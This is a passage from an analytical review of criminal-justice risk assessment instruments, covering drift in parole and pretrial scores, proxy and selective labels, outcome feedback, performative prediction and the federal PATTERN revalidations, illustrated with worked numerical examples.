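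The researchers infer that adjusting the intercept could not fully correct the bias. That seems right, although the evidence that the weights changed is weaker than the evidence that the base rate changed. The full comparison covers ten weights besides the intercept, and with so many tests the smallest differences could be chance. The researchers also acknowledge that which weights change depends on the factors in the model. The shift in the intercept has the strongest statistical support, and the lasso model still ranked people by risk almost as well as before, so a simple recalibration would probably have removed much of its error.

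The study has important limits as a test of the instruments courts use. It sampled the city's children, most of whom the police never arrested, while bail and parole scores apply to people who already have a case or a conviction. Montana and colleagues call for the same analysis on samples with criminal records. Arrests reflect police activity as well as crime, and an earlier analysis of the same data attributed the difference between the cohorts to changes in behaviour and changes in enforcement in roughly equal parts. The cohorts also grew up on either side of an unusual decline in which Chicago's major types of arrest fell by at least two-thirds.

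### Scores that held

The federal parole score offers the best evidence of stability. The tests before its adoption covered people released in a single year, so they could not show how its accuracy would change over time. *Salient Factor Score Validation* (Hoffman and Beck, 1976) then tested the score on prisoners released in 1972.

A later revalidation followed 1,260 people released in 1976 for a year each. Success meant no new arrest and no warrant for a parole violation. The share of successes in each score group was about the same as among people released in 1970, 1971 and 1972, and the statistic for predictive power was also stable, which is evidence that both calibration and ranking held up. The sample covered only certain metropolitan areas, and 563 of the 1,260 people were not randomly selected, but it was large enough to reveal a serious decline in accuracy. For example, if a group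 of 315 people, a quarter of the sample, had originally failed at 30% and its rate had then fallen by 4% a year, roughly as violation rates in Illinois did, the rate after six years would be about 23.5%. If the true rate had stayed at 30%, the observed rate would usually be within 5 points of that.

The Parole Commission had cut its Salient Factor Score from nine items to seven by April 1977. In August 1981 it introduced a third revision, SFS 81, which gave less weight to facts outside the criminal record. Researchers tested SFS 81 on prisoners released in 1970–72, 1978 and 1987, using FBI records and a uniform three-year follow-up. It retained its predictive accuracy across the 17 years and still separated prisoners by risk.

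The federal record is better evidence that an instrument stayed stable for six years in actual use than that it did so for 17. The Commission adopted SFS 81 after the people in the first two samples had left prison, so those samples show that the score would have worked in the past. Only the people in the 1987 sample were released after the adoption, six years later. The 1976 study also looked six years ahead. The evidence that the failure rates themselves stayed stable is clearest for the 1970s.

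California's Base Expectancy scale appears to have lasted even longer. Researchers built it from the files of 873 men paroled in 1956. *Long-Term Predictive Utility of the Base Expectancy Score* (1993) reports a test on 6,000 men chosen to represent the state's prison population in the early 1960s. The scale's predictive validity was stable over more than 25 years. It also predicted outcomes other than the one its designers had used, and it did as well as models based on more recent ideas about criminal careers.

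But these 6,000 men all entered the study at about the same time, within a decade of the men whose records were used to build the scale. The test shows that a score calculated in the 1960s still had predictive value for the same men in the 1980s. It does not show that the scale would have worked for men who entered prison in the 1980s, which is what matters for drift. Predictive validity also measures how well scores rank people by risk, not whether the predicted rates are right.

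### Why some scores held and others did not

The table below sets the cases side by side.

| Instrument | Built on | Tested on | Ranking | Predicted rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois table of 1938 | Paroles, 1925–35 | Paroles, 1936–44 | Order of groups largely kept | Much too high |
| Sanders's federal table | Releases, 1933–34 | Releases in the next six months | Erratic | Erratic |
| Federal parole score | Releases, 1970 | Releases, 1971, 1972 and 1976 | Stable | Stable |
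| SFS 81 | In use from 1981 | Releases, 1970–72, 1978 and 1987 | Stable | Less certain |
| Base Expectancy | Paroles, 1956 | Prisoners of the early 1960s, over 25 years | Stable | Not established |
| Chicago models | Births, 1979–88 | Births in the mid-1990s | Slightly to clearly worse | 56% to 89% too high |

Researchers disagree partly because they use different measures. Claims of long stability rest mainly on how well instruments rank people by risk, while reports of failure rest mainly on the accuracy of predicted rates. Illinois and Chicago show that an instrument can keep ranking people consistently while its predicted rates become inaccurate. Stable ranking is also a modest achievement if an instrument had little accuracy to lose. Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan examined 22 published tables and found that they reduced prediction errors by an average of only 16% compared with making the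 same prediction for everyone.

The measure cannot explain everything, however, because the federal score's success rates also held between 1970 and 1976. In Illinois and Chicago, the rates for people with the same score fell sharply. Without a similar check on the federal score during a sharp change in arrests, it is impossible to tell whether the score was robust or was only tested while arrests were stable.

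Another possible explanation is that criminal-history items stay predictive for longer than facts about work, family or neighbourhood. The Parole Commission moved towards criminal-history items, and in Chicago the family factors shifted most. Adding recent arrests there also reduced the overprediction, but the researchers shortened the outcome period at the same time, which may account for some of the reduction. Ohlin's evidence points the other way, because the 12 factors that survived included family contact, home life and job prospects. The meaning of an arrest record can also change over time. Sampson (2026), in *Criminal Risk Assessment and the Character Trap*, reports that drug arrests in Chicago fell by 90% between 1995 and 2020 and that disorder arrests almost vanished. A man with two disorder arrests from 1996 may therefore have behaved no worse than a younger man with none.

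Sampson, one of the Chicago study's researchers, adds that arrests fell most among the most disadvantaged young people, particularly poor Black youth. That could explain why family poverty stopped predicting arrest in the younger cohort. It also suggests that a risk factor, whether or not it comes from a criminal record, is most vulnerable to drift when it marks a group whose circumstances are changing faster than everyone else's.

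How long an instrument stays accurate may also depend on the kind of people it covers. In *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories over the last quarter-century*, Neil, Sampson and Nagin (2021) sorted the same Chicago participants by their pattern of arrests from age 10 to 33. Most people had almost no arrests, a middle group had some, and a small group had many, averaging 1.4 arrests at age 19 alone. The middle group made up 21% of the older cohort but under 9% of the younger one. The high-arrest group shrank much less, from 4.9% to 3.7%, and that difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for background.

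If prison and parole populations come mostly from the high-arrest group, their scores might drift less than a score for the general population. They could still drift, though. The same study found that almost a third of the difference in arrest rates between the cohorts at ages 17 to 24 came from people in the same group having different numbers of arrests, overwhelmingly in the high-arrest group. About the same share of people belonged to that group in each cohort, but the number of arrests typical of its members was different for people born later.

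### The speed of drift

These cases give a rough estimate of how fast the rates changed. In Illinois the average violation rate fell from 44% to 29% between two periods whose midpoints are about ten years apart, a relative fall of roughly 4% a year. In Chicago the cohorts' average birth dates are about 12 years apart, and the calibration slopes imply a fall of 4% to 5% for each year of birth. The similarity may be a coincidence, because Illinois counted parole violations and the Chicago study counted any arrest in early adulthood. In the federal system there was almost no change between 1970 and 1976.

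At a decline of 4% a year, an instrument that is perfectly calibrated at launch gives forecasts about 23% too high after five years and 50% too high after ten. Montana and colleagues note that developers commonly leave instruments unchanged for ten or even fifteen years, and New York City did not update its pretrial instrument from 2003 to 2020. Not every old instrument is off by this much, because arrest trends have since levelled off or reversed in many places. An official who assumed a constant 4% decline could therefore get forecasts that are too low. Ohlin's annual adjustment was a better idea than a fixed correction because only recent outcomes can show the current trend.

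Sampson argues that updating alone cannot solve the problem, because a model must also capture how the meaning of its risk factors changes between cohorts. Montana and colleagues suggest measuring the social forces that affect a whole cohort, giving recent cases more weight in training, and updating more often. The neighbourhood figures they added in Chicago were a small, unsuccessful test of the first idea. The other two are closer to Ohlin's moving window of cases. Re-estimating the risk factors' weights at each update would answer much of Sampson's objection.

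Even a frequently updated instrument has to rely on old data if its outcome takes years to observe. Researchers cannot know whether someone was arrested between 17 and 24 until that person turns 25, so the youngest people in the training data would be eight years older than the 17-year-olds the model scores. If arrest rates fall 4% with each successive birth year, the model's forecasts would be about 39% too high on its first day of use. A bail instrument that predicts arrest over a few months has a much shorter delay, so officials can keep it close to current conditions if they collect the outcomes.

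## Outcomes shaped by the decisions they are used to judge

Recent outcomes keep an instrument accurate only if they measure the event that courts care about, and the justice system helps to produce many of those outcomes. Police choose where to patrol and whom to arrest, so arrests are an imperfect measure of crime (proxy labels). Judges choose who goes free, so nobody can see what the people in jail would have done if released (selective labels). Supervision changes what people do after officials have scored them (outcome feedback). Each of these problems can make a sound instrument appear to drift, or hide real drift in a bad one.

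### Proxy labels

A proxy label is a recorded outcome that stands in for the one of interest. Courts want to know whether a person will commit a crime, but no agency records every crime, so developers train their instruments on arrests. The danger of flight is a legal ground for holding someone, and bail tools use missed hearings as a proxy for flight. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) notes that people in surveys blame work, scheduling and transport for missing court. A score trained on missed hearings will therefore flag some people who would attend if they had bus fare.

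Parole data have similar faults. Officers watch parolees closely, so they find more violations. An officer who returns someone to prison for breaking a rule also ends the period in which the police could arrest that person for a new crime.

Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 100 people on release with the same criminal record, and 40 in each commit a new offence within a year. Police catch half of the offenders in North and a quarter of those in South, so North has 20 arrests and South has 10. An instrument that takes account of the district will forecast arrest rates of 20% and 10%. It will appear perfectly calibrated when validated against arrest records, although people in the two districts reoffend at the same rate.

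If the police then move officers out of North and catch only a quarter of offenders there, arrests fall to 10 and the forecast of 20% is double the actual arrest rate. The instrument has drifted as a forecast of arrest, although offending has not changed. A change in policing can also hide a change in offending. If offending in North halved while the police began to catch every offender, there would still be 20 arrests and the instrument would pass its check. In Chicago, where changes in behaviour and enforcement both contributed to the fall in arrests, a revalidation study could not separate their effects using arrest records alone.

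Developers can choose an outcome over which the police have less discretion, such as arrest for a violent crime, but Bao and colleagues cite research in which arrest rates for violent offences still varied with features of the offence, including race. Researchers can also ask people what crimes they have committed. Self-reports improve the measurement of crime, but few people will answer honestly unless researchers can promise that the answers will never reach the police.

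Researchers can also calculate how much their conclusions depend on the unknown share of offenders whom police catch. If they believe this share is between a quarter and a half, then 20 arrests per 100 people imply between 40 and 80 offenders. That range is wide, but this particular error does not affect any decision that would be the same at both ends.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues that developers should not always use all the available data, contrary to the common view. When the label is a proxy, an input can improve the forecast of arrest but worsen the forecast of crime. The paper recommends leaving out an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, it is associated with more arrests but less crime, or the reverse. If offending in North were slightly lower than in South, this rule would exclude district as an input, because North would still have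 far more arrests. The study used 25,918 felony arrest cases but had to simulate who had really offended, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

Analyzing a dataset cannot settle how biased its own labels are. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes this point about health data, where a difference between two groups may come from biased diagnoses or from real differences in illness, and finding out which may take a dedicated experiment. Documenting a label's limitations takes much less work. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that dataset publishers flag any label that is a proxy or depends on someone's discretion. Arrest meets both criteria, since it is a proxy for offending and depends on police discretion.

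### Selective labels

Labels are selective when officials can observe an outcome only for people who received a particular decision. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, introduced the term and used bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if the judge releases them.

Suppose 100 defendants have the same score. The judge notices things the score leaves out, such as a threat made in the courtroom, and detains the 40 who seem most dangerous.

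| Group | People | Would fail if released | Failures on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 60 | 12 (20%) | 12 |
| Detained | 40 | 20 (50%) | none possible |
| All | 100 | 32 (32%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |

A developer who trains an instrument on this record will assign the score a 20% risk. Every later validation will confirm that figure as long as judges keep detaining the same sort of people. If a reform then leads the court to release everyone, 32 of every 100 will fail, which is 60% more than the forecast. A maintainer who looks for dataset shift will diagnose concept shift, even though the defendants have not changed. If a crackdown instead led judges to release only the safest 30 people, the recorded failure rate would fall and the instrument would appear to overpredict.

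The size of the error depends on how much the judge knows. If the judge had picked the 40 at random, both groups would fail at 32% and the record would be accurate. The same problem occurs wherever one decision determines what anyone can learn. *Fair and Effective Policing for Neighborhood Safety* describes this problem in police stops, where officers decide which drivers to search and so influence which crimes enter the data.

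Without further assumptions, the record can only place the true failure rate within a range. Anywhere from none to all of the 40 detained people might have failed if released, so the true number of failures lies between 12 and 52. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering the same gap as a student consultant to a microlender, which had repayment records only for the loans its officers had approved. The range widens with the number of people the humans turned down but the algorithm would accept.

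Two sets of decisions can narrow the range. Suppose two judges hear similar cases and each release 60 of every 100 defendants. The first judge's releases include 12 failures and 48 successes, and the second judge's include 22 failures. If all defendants were released, at least 48 in 100 would therefore succeed and at least 22 would fail, which puts the number of failures between 22 and 52.

#### Using differences between judges

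Some judges release more people than others, and where courts assign cases more or less at random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses these facts in a method called contraction. The analyst starts with the people released by the most lenient judges and removes those with the highest scores until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The analyst then compares failures among the remaining people with failures among those the stricter judge released. Outcomes are available for everyone in the comparison, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate what detained people would have done.

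*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used records of 758,027 New York City defendants from 2008 to 2013 to compare judges' detention decisions with an algorithm's ranking of defendants by their risk of missing a court date. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth detained another 6.6% of defendants and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. If the extra detentions had followed the algorithm's ranking, missed court dates would have fallen by 20.1%. The algorithm could have matched the judges' 9.9% reduction by detaining another 2.8% of defendants.

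This comparison assumes that, among people with the same algorithmic score, those whom lenient judges release are on average as risky as those whom strict judges release. The researchers report evidence for this assumption, but it is a strong one. If judges of equal skill had useful private information, the strict ones would release safer people, as the judge in the worked example does. Agreement between forecasts and outcomes among released defendants cannot show whether the assumption holds, because the researchers trained the algorithm on released defendants.

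Contraction also provides no information about the 17.1% of defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained. To estimate what would happen if the algorithm's ranking fully replaced the judges', Kleinberg and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes using those of released people with similar records. They calculated that the algorithm could cut failures by 24.7% without detaining more people, or detentions by 41.8% without more failures. In the worked example, the same technique would estimate the 40 detained people's risk at 20% instead of 50%. The researchers argue that such errors were small in New York and found similar results under fairly extreme assumptions, but the estimated reductions are less reliable than the comparison between judges.

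Economists also extrapolate across judges to estimate the failure rate if everyone were released. Suppose that a strict judge releases 600 of 1,000 defendants and 120 fail (20%), while a lenient one releases 800 of 1,000 and 208 fail (26%). The failure rate rises by 6 points when the release rate rises by 20, so a straight line gives 32% when everyone is released. Using the lenient judge's record alone, economists could only place that rate between 20.8% and 40.8%. The more precise estimate assumes that the trend continues for the 200 defendants the lenient judge detained.

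It also assumes that judges differ in strictness but not in skill. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example in which that is false. Three judges decide whether people are liable for negligence, and the judge who finds the most people liable is also the most accurate. Treated as bail decisions, the example has 1,000 defendants, 600 of whom would fail if released. The judges release 41%, 46% and 49% of the defendants, and 7%, 39% and 55% of those released fail. A line through these points gives a failure rate above 100% before the release rate reaches 60%, although the true failure rate for all defendants is 60%. The error is obvious here, but a smaller difference in skill would produce a wrong answer that looks plausible.

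#### Releasing some people by lottery

A court could release a random few of the people whom it would otherwise detain. Suppose it would normally release 60 of 100 defendants, 12 of whom fail, and detain the other 40. If it released 10 of the 40 at random and 5 of them failed, each of the 10 would stand for 4 people, and the estimate for releasing all 100 defendants would be 12 + 4 × 5 = 32 failures. Ten people are too few for a reliable estimate, since chance alone could easily produce 2 failures or 8. With 100 random releases from several such groups, the margin of error for the failure rate among people who would otherwise be detained would be about 10 percentage points.

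About 50 of those 100 people would miss court or face a new arrest, and some of the arrests would be for crimes with victims. The other 50 would avoid a needless stay in jail. A lottery that detained people whom the judge would have freed would be indefensible, and it would also be useless here because the record already covers people whom judges release.

Courts can reduce the danger by restricting the lottery to people near the cut-off for detention, but the result then applies only to those people. If the lottery covered only the 10 least risky of the 40 and they failed at 35%, applying their rate to all 40 would give a total of 26 failures, well short of 32. Such a lottery would show whether the court should move its cut-off slightly, but not what would happen if the court abolished detention.

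*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes a way to fill in missing outcomes without putting anyone at risk. If experts reliably make the same decision about a certain kind of case, the developer infers the outcome from that decision. For example, if nearly every judge detains people with a particular record, the developer would count them as likely failures. The method assumes that agreement reflects expertise. If judges shared a prejudice, the instrument would learn it, and no outcome would contradict it as long as judges kept detaining the people concerned.

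### Outcome feedback

Outcome feedback occurs when a prediction prompts a decision that changes the outcome officials later record and use to judge or retrain the instrument.

Suppose that a probation department gives intensive support to anyone whose forecast risk of failure is above 40%. One group has a forecast of 50%, and half the group would fail without support. With support, 30% fail. A revalidation study compares the 50% forecast with the 30% outcome and finds overprediction, so the department lowers the group's forecast to 30%. That is below the threshold, so the support stops and half the group fails. The next revalidation finds underprediction, and the department raises the forecast back to 50%. The original forecast was correct for people without support, but the department treated the effect of its support as a forecasting error.

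Closer supervision can also raise the number of recorded failures. Suppose officers visit and drug-test a group every week, and its forecast and recorded failure rates are both 40%. Perhaps 60% would have failed without supervision, and the officers' help prevented a third of those failures. Or perhaps only 25% would have failed, and the extra checks exposed violations by another 15% of the group that nobody would otherwise have noticed. The group's record is the same in both cases, but the department should keep the supervision in the first and probably reduce it in the second.

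Feedback occurs only if officials act on the score, and how much they do so can vary. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied risk scores at felony sentencing. Defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores shorter ones, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. A correction for feedback could therefore become inaccurate within a few years.

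*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models software that sends patrols to places where police have already found crime. The model is an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each neighbourhood. Each day the department draws a ball and patrols the matching neighbourhood. If officers find a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour. If neighbourhood A has even slightly more crime than neighbourhood B, A's colour gradually fills the urn until almost every patrol goes to A. If the two have equal crime, the split of patrols depends on luck in the early draws.

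The researchers correct the loop by ignoring some of the crimes that patrols find. The department counts a crime found in area A only with a probability equal to the share of patrols that go elsewhere. If 80% of patrols go to A and the rest go to B, it counts one in five of the crimes it finds in A and four in five of those it finds in B. The number counted in A is then proportional to 0.8 × 0.2 × A's crime rate, and the number counted in B to 0.2 × 0.8 × B's crime rate. Because 0.8 × 0.2 equals 0.2 × 0.8, the patrols settle in proportion to the real crime rates. Crimes that residents report weaken the loop but do not remove it.

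The repair works because the department knows the exact probability of each patrol. A court doesn't know the exact probability of a judge's decision, so a lottery is very valuable there because it supplies a known probability.

### Zombie predictions

Koepke and Robinson (2018), in *Danger Ahead*, describe a form of drift that bail reform can cause. Many places adopted risk instruments alongside other changes, such as text reminders, drug counselling and fewer demands for cash bail. The training data predated these changes, so the forecasts are based on people who were not reminded of their court dates. Koepke and Robinson call the results "zombie predictions" because they revive old data from the system being reformed.

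Koepke and Robinson expect forecasts based on old data to overestimate risk. A draft of their article said that old data "will lead to" overestimates, but their later summary says only that such data "may cause" them, and the evidence supports this weaker wording.

The Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool's developers released a revised version in October 2012, seven months before the state's bail reform became law. The table compares the forecasts for the tool's four risk categories with what happened in Denver in 2013. The "Odds" columns give the actual odds of failure divided by the forecast odds.

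| Category | New offence: forecast | Denver | Odds | Missed court: forecast | Denver | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 3% | × 0.31 | 5% | 7% | × 1.43 |
| 2 | 20% | 8% | × 0.35 | 15% | 11% | × 0.70 |
| 3 | 31% | 15% | × 0.39 | 23% | 16% | × 0.64 |
| 4 | 42% | 18% | × 0.30 | 49% | 20% | × 0.26 |

Seven of the eight forecasts were too high, some by more than half. For new offences the multipliers are all between 0.30 and 0.39, so a single new intercept would have corrected nearly all the error. For missed hearings they range from 1.43 to 0.26. The categories are still in the right order, but the gap between the safest and riskiest people had shrunk from 44 points to 13, which adjusting the intercept cannot correct.

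It is much less clear whether reform caused these errors. The new law covered at most part of 2013, yet the rates were no lower overall in 2014, when 23% of the highest category missed court. In 2013, Denver placed 23% of its defendants in the highest category, although the developers had expected 8%. If clerks there scored people more harshly than the developers had, they would have placed some people who belonged in category 3 in category 4, lowering its failure rate. Koepke and Robinson acknowledge that the reason for the difference is unclear. Selective labels may also contribute, because the rates cover only people whom judges released.

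The errors also vary by place and by outcome. In Mesa County in 2014, 21% of people in category 2 were charged with a new offence, close to the forecast of 20%. In category 4, the forecast was 42% but only 28% were charged. At its highest score, the Public Safety Assessment forecast that 40% of people would miss a hearing, and 30% did. Its forecast for new arrests was closer, at 55% compared with an actual rate of 52%.

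Overestimates of risk can also sustain themselves. Koepke and Robinson imagine a single mother who needs only a phone reminder to get to court. An outdated forecast puts her in a higher risk category, which brings a curfew and monthly in-person meetings. She struggles to fit these around work and children and misses some hearings, so the forecast appears to have been right. They cite research in which low-risk defendants did worse under such conditions than without any. In a study of Harris County, Texas, pretrial detention increased the share of defendants who faced new felony charges within a year by more than 30%.

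New Jersey may be an example of the first step in this process. Its courts detained 18.1% of eligible defendants in 2017, while planners had expected 5.1% under the state's framework for turning scores into recommendations. But defendants may have faced more serious charges than expected, or judges may have been stricter than the framework, and the state had not published the data needed to distinguish these explanations.

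Koepke and Robinson propose using recent local data and continuously comparing forecasts with outcomes. This would have exposed the errors in Denver, but it would not expose a forecast that came true because of the decisions it led to.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave this situation a mathematical form in *Performative Prediction*. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from one fixed distribution. In their theory the distribution depends on the model in use. If officials deploy a model with parameters θ, people's facts and outcomes follow a distribution D(θ). The loss, which is the average penalty for wrong forecasts, then has to be measured on the distribution that the model induces:

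performative risk of θ = average of loss(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is *performatively stable* if, on the data that its own use produces, no other model would have a lower loss. Retraining on those data therefore gives the same model again. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that its own use produces.

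A forecast can match the recorded failure rate even when supervision based on that forecast has greatly raised the rate. Suppose that officers watch people more closely when their forecast is higher, and so find more violations, and that the recorded failure rate is 20% plus 0.7 times the forecast. A forecast of 40% then produces a recorded rate of 48%. If the department recalibrates to 48%, the recorded rate rises to 53.6%, and after the next recalibration it rises to 57.5%. Repeated recalibration converges to 66.7%, where the forecast equals the recorded rate and a revalidation study would find perfect calibration. If officers had treated everyone as having no risk, only 20% would have had a failure on record.

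Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting failure as 1 and success as 0. The stable forecast has an average penalty of 0.22. A forecast of 100% has an average penalty of 0.10, because officers then watch so closely that 90% of people fail. The 100% forecast is the optimal point only in the sense that it is the most accurate, and it makes nearly everyone fail.

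Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the model. The weaker the response, the closer the stable and optimal points must be. In the example, the recorded rate moves 7 points for every 10-point change in the forecast, which is weak enough for retraining to converge but too strong to keep the stable point close to the optimal one.

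The probation department with a 40% threshold has no stable point. Any forecast above 40% leads to a failure rate of 30%, and any forecast at or below 40% leads to a rate of 50%, so no forecast matches its own result. A hard threshold violates the condition of a weak response, because a tiny change in the forecast across the threshold changes the failure rate by 20 points. A forecast just above 40% has the lowest squared penalty, even though it matches nobody's actual risk with or without support, because it is as close to the resulting 30% as a forecast can be while still triggering the support.

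### Measuring risk without the intervention

The department can avoid this difficulty by forecasting something that its own response cannot change. Bao and colleagues mention *counterfactual risk assessments*, which estimate what would happen under a specified decision, such as release without support. The group's forecast would then stay at 50%, and a 30% failure rate among people with support would reflect the effect of the programme, not an error in the instrument. The 50% would still need checking, but the department supports everyone in the group, so it has no outcomes for people released without support.

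The department could check by giving a random sample of the group ordinary supervision instead. In a sample of 80, about 40 would fail, with a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points, which is precise enough to reject a rate of 30%. If the support works, about 16 of the 80 will fail who would have succeeded with it. The check causes no additional failures when there are more eligible people than places, because someone has to go without, and a lottery is a fair way to choose. If the support does harm, the people in the sample are better off without it. The department would have to repeat the check every few years, since the failure rate without support can also drift.

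A fixed threshold can partly substitute for a lottery. People with forecasts just above and just below 40% are nearly alike, but only those above it receive support, so the difference in their outcomes estimates the effect of support. This works only if staff do not raise scores past the threshold for people they want to help. It also does not estimate the effect on people with a 70% forecast.

Developers can also model the intervention from existing records, using the support each person received to estimate the outcome with and without it. The records must contain every fact that influenced both the decision and the outcome. If officers give programme places to the people who seem most motivated, and the records omit motivation, participants might fail at 30% and others at 50% even if the programme did nothing. The approach also needs some people in each risk group who went without support,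 so it cannot help a department that has never made an exception to its rule for assigning support.

Some evidence suggests that unrecorded facts matter less than one might fear. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict each judge's decisions from the recorded facts, then simulated releasing defendants in the order the model suggested. This simulated judge clearly outperformed the real ones, which suggests that whatever else influenced the judges was mostly noise. The finding depends on how the study handled missing outcomes and comes from bail decisions in one city, so it may not apply to probation officers who have known a person for months.

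A court can avoid most of the ethical problems of randomising decisions by randomising whether the judge sees the risk score. The judge still decides every case, but sees the score only in randomly chosen ones.

| | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Detained | 400 | 300 |
| Released and failed | 120 | 130 |
| Detained who would have failed | T − 120 | T − 130 |
| Detained who would have succeeded | 520 − T | 430 − T |

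T is the unknown number of people in each thousand who would fail if released. Random assignment makes T about the same in both columns, so it cancels out when one column is subtracted from the other. Showing the score led to 10 more failures and spared 90 people a needless detention. The court knows both numbers, but whether the exchange is good depends on how the public weighs a failure against an unnecessary stay in jail.

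D'Amour's article is a commentary on Ben-Michael and colleagues, who developed this method and applied it in 2025 to a randomised trial of a bail instrument. They found that the instrument's recommendations did not improve the accuracy of a judge's decisions about cash bail. The method assumes that an outcome depends on the decision and not on how the judge reached it. This assumption would be false if a high score stayed in the file and led a supervising officer to watch the person more closely. Because T cancels out, the trial can show whether a score helps judges, but it cannot provide the true failure rates that a maintainer would need to recalibrate the instrument.

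## Why revalidation lapses

New York City's Criminal Justice Agency developed an instrument in 2003 to help judges decide whom to release before trial. According to Montana and colleagues, the city then used it without an update until 2020. If failure rates had fallen by 4% a year, roughly as parole violations did in Illinois, the forecasts would have been double the true rate by 2020. The dates alone do not prove an error of that size, because failures before trial may have followed a different trend, and an agency may leave a score alone because a check found nothing wrong. But a shortage of records cannot explain the 17-year gap, because Kleinberg and colleagues built a new algorithm from the records of city defendants from 2008 to 2013.

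### A yearly review required by law

The federal prison system has a stricter rule. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Attorney General to review and validate the prisons' risk instrument every year and publish the results. The Federal Bureau of Prisons began using that instrument, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs (PATTERN), in January 2020. It has 15 items, with separate scales for general and violent reoffending and separate weights for men and women. On the men's general scale, 6 to 39 points means low risk and 40 to 54 means medium risk. A 29-year-old man with 42 points is at medium risk. At his first assessment after he turns 30, the age item falls from 28 points to 21, and his new total of 35 puts him at low risk.

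Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards an earlier transfer out of prison for every 30 days in the scheme. They earn 15 days if they score as minimum or low risk on both scales and their risk does not rise over two assessments in a row.

The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the Justice Department, runs the reviews with outside consultants. The *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) followed 40,293 people for three years after their release between October 2018 and September 2019. Reoffending meant a return to federal custody or any new arrest, apart from most traffic offences. The four scales had AUCs between 0.745 and 0.776, close to the 0.75 to 0.79 in the *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). Among men, 9.6% of the minimum-risk group reoffended, 31.4% of the low group, 58.9%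 of the medium group and 77.5% of the high group.

Errors in building PATTERN, rather than drift, led to its largest changes. An independent check of its data and computer files, reported in January 2021, found discrepancies in how its builders had scored, coded and defined the items. The Bureau corrected the scoring errors on its forms but kept the old weights while the Justice Department consulted an independent committee and others on how to recalculate them. The consultants then rebuilt the tool from corrected data, and the department adopted the result, version 1.3, in April 2022. By then, staff had used weights from the faulty data for more than two years. That month the Attorney General also moved the cut-offs between risk groups, which reduced the tool's racial impact.

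The reviews also found that people of different races with the same score reoffend at different rates, a problem that version 1.3 neither worsened nor solved. The table shows the gaps in general reoffending among people released in 2018–19, in percentage points, compared with white people of the same sex and score.

| Group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 6.6 lower | 7.9 lower |
| Hispanic | 4.3 lower | 4.4 lower |
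| Asian | 9.3 lower | 9.9 lower (not statistically significant) |
| Native American | 12.5 higher | 11.1 higher |

The tool overpredicts risk relative to white people where the rate is lower. The gap had grown since the previous year's cohort for Black men and Black women, from 6.9 to 7.9 points for the women, and shrunk for Hispanic men.

Like the AUC, these comparisons between groups would barely change if reoffending fell uniformly. A careful reader could find the fall by comparing the published rates for each risk level from one year's report to the next. But the consultants' analysis plan includes no expected rates to compare with the observed ones, a comparison that would have exposed the problem with the Illinois table of 1938.

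Reviews have also fallen behind schedule. The Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* lists reviews of PATTERN from January 2021, December 2021, March 2023 and August 2024, at intervals of 11, 15 and 17 months. In January 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, still gave August 2024 as the date of the latest review. GAO's *Federal Prisons* nonetheless concludes that the department validated PATTERN annually, as the Act requires. A separate duty to report to Congress on the Act as a whole expired in 2025, and GAO has asked Congress to consider extending it.

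Even so, the difference from New York is large. Four reviews published in under four years led to a corrected tool and a public measure of its racial gaps.

### The wait for a finding

Part of the delay is unavoidable. Suppose an agency wants to test a score on one year's releases, with two years of follow-up.

| Step | Months needed | Months since the first release |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble a year of releases | 12 | 12 |
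| Follow the last person for two years | 24 | 36 |
| Wait for late entries in police and court records | 6 | 42 |
| Analyse the data and publish | 6 | 48 |

The finding arrives four years after the first person in the cohort left prison and three and a half years after the average release. If rates fall by 4% a year, a forecast fitted to this cohort is about 15% too high when it appears. An agency that starts a new cohort every year will receive a finding every year after the first four. An agency that starts only after a complaint will wait four years for its first finding, and the official who asked for it may have left by then.

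PATTERN has taken longer. The review came out in August 2024, nearly six years after the first people in the latest cohort left prison in October 2018. Follow-up lasted three years instead of two, and publication came 23 months after follow-up ended.

The annual reviews had not yet tested PATTERN in use. Everyone in the first four reviews left prison before the Bureau of Prisons adopted the tool, so the consultants calculated their scores afterwards from old records. The next cohort, released between October 2019 and September 2020, is the first to include people whom staff scored before release. Its results will be hard to interpret, because the pandemic affected both early releases and policing. In a 2025 case before the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, the government described PATTERN as reviewed and validated annually. The reviews were roughly annual, but no published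 review covered anyone released after September 2019.

Scores recalculated from old records can also differ from those that staff assign. The Bureau counts prisoners on a waiting list for a high-school equivalency course as participants, but the consultants, like the tool's builders, do not. The difference is worth three points on the women's general scale.

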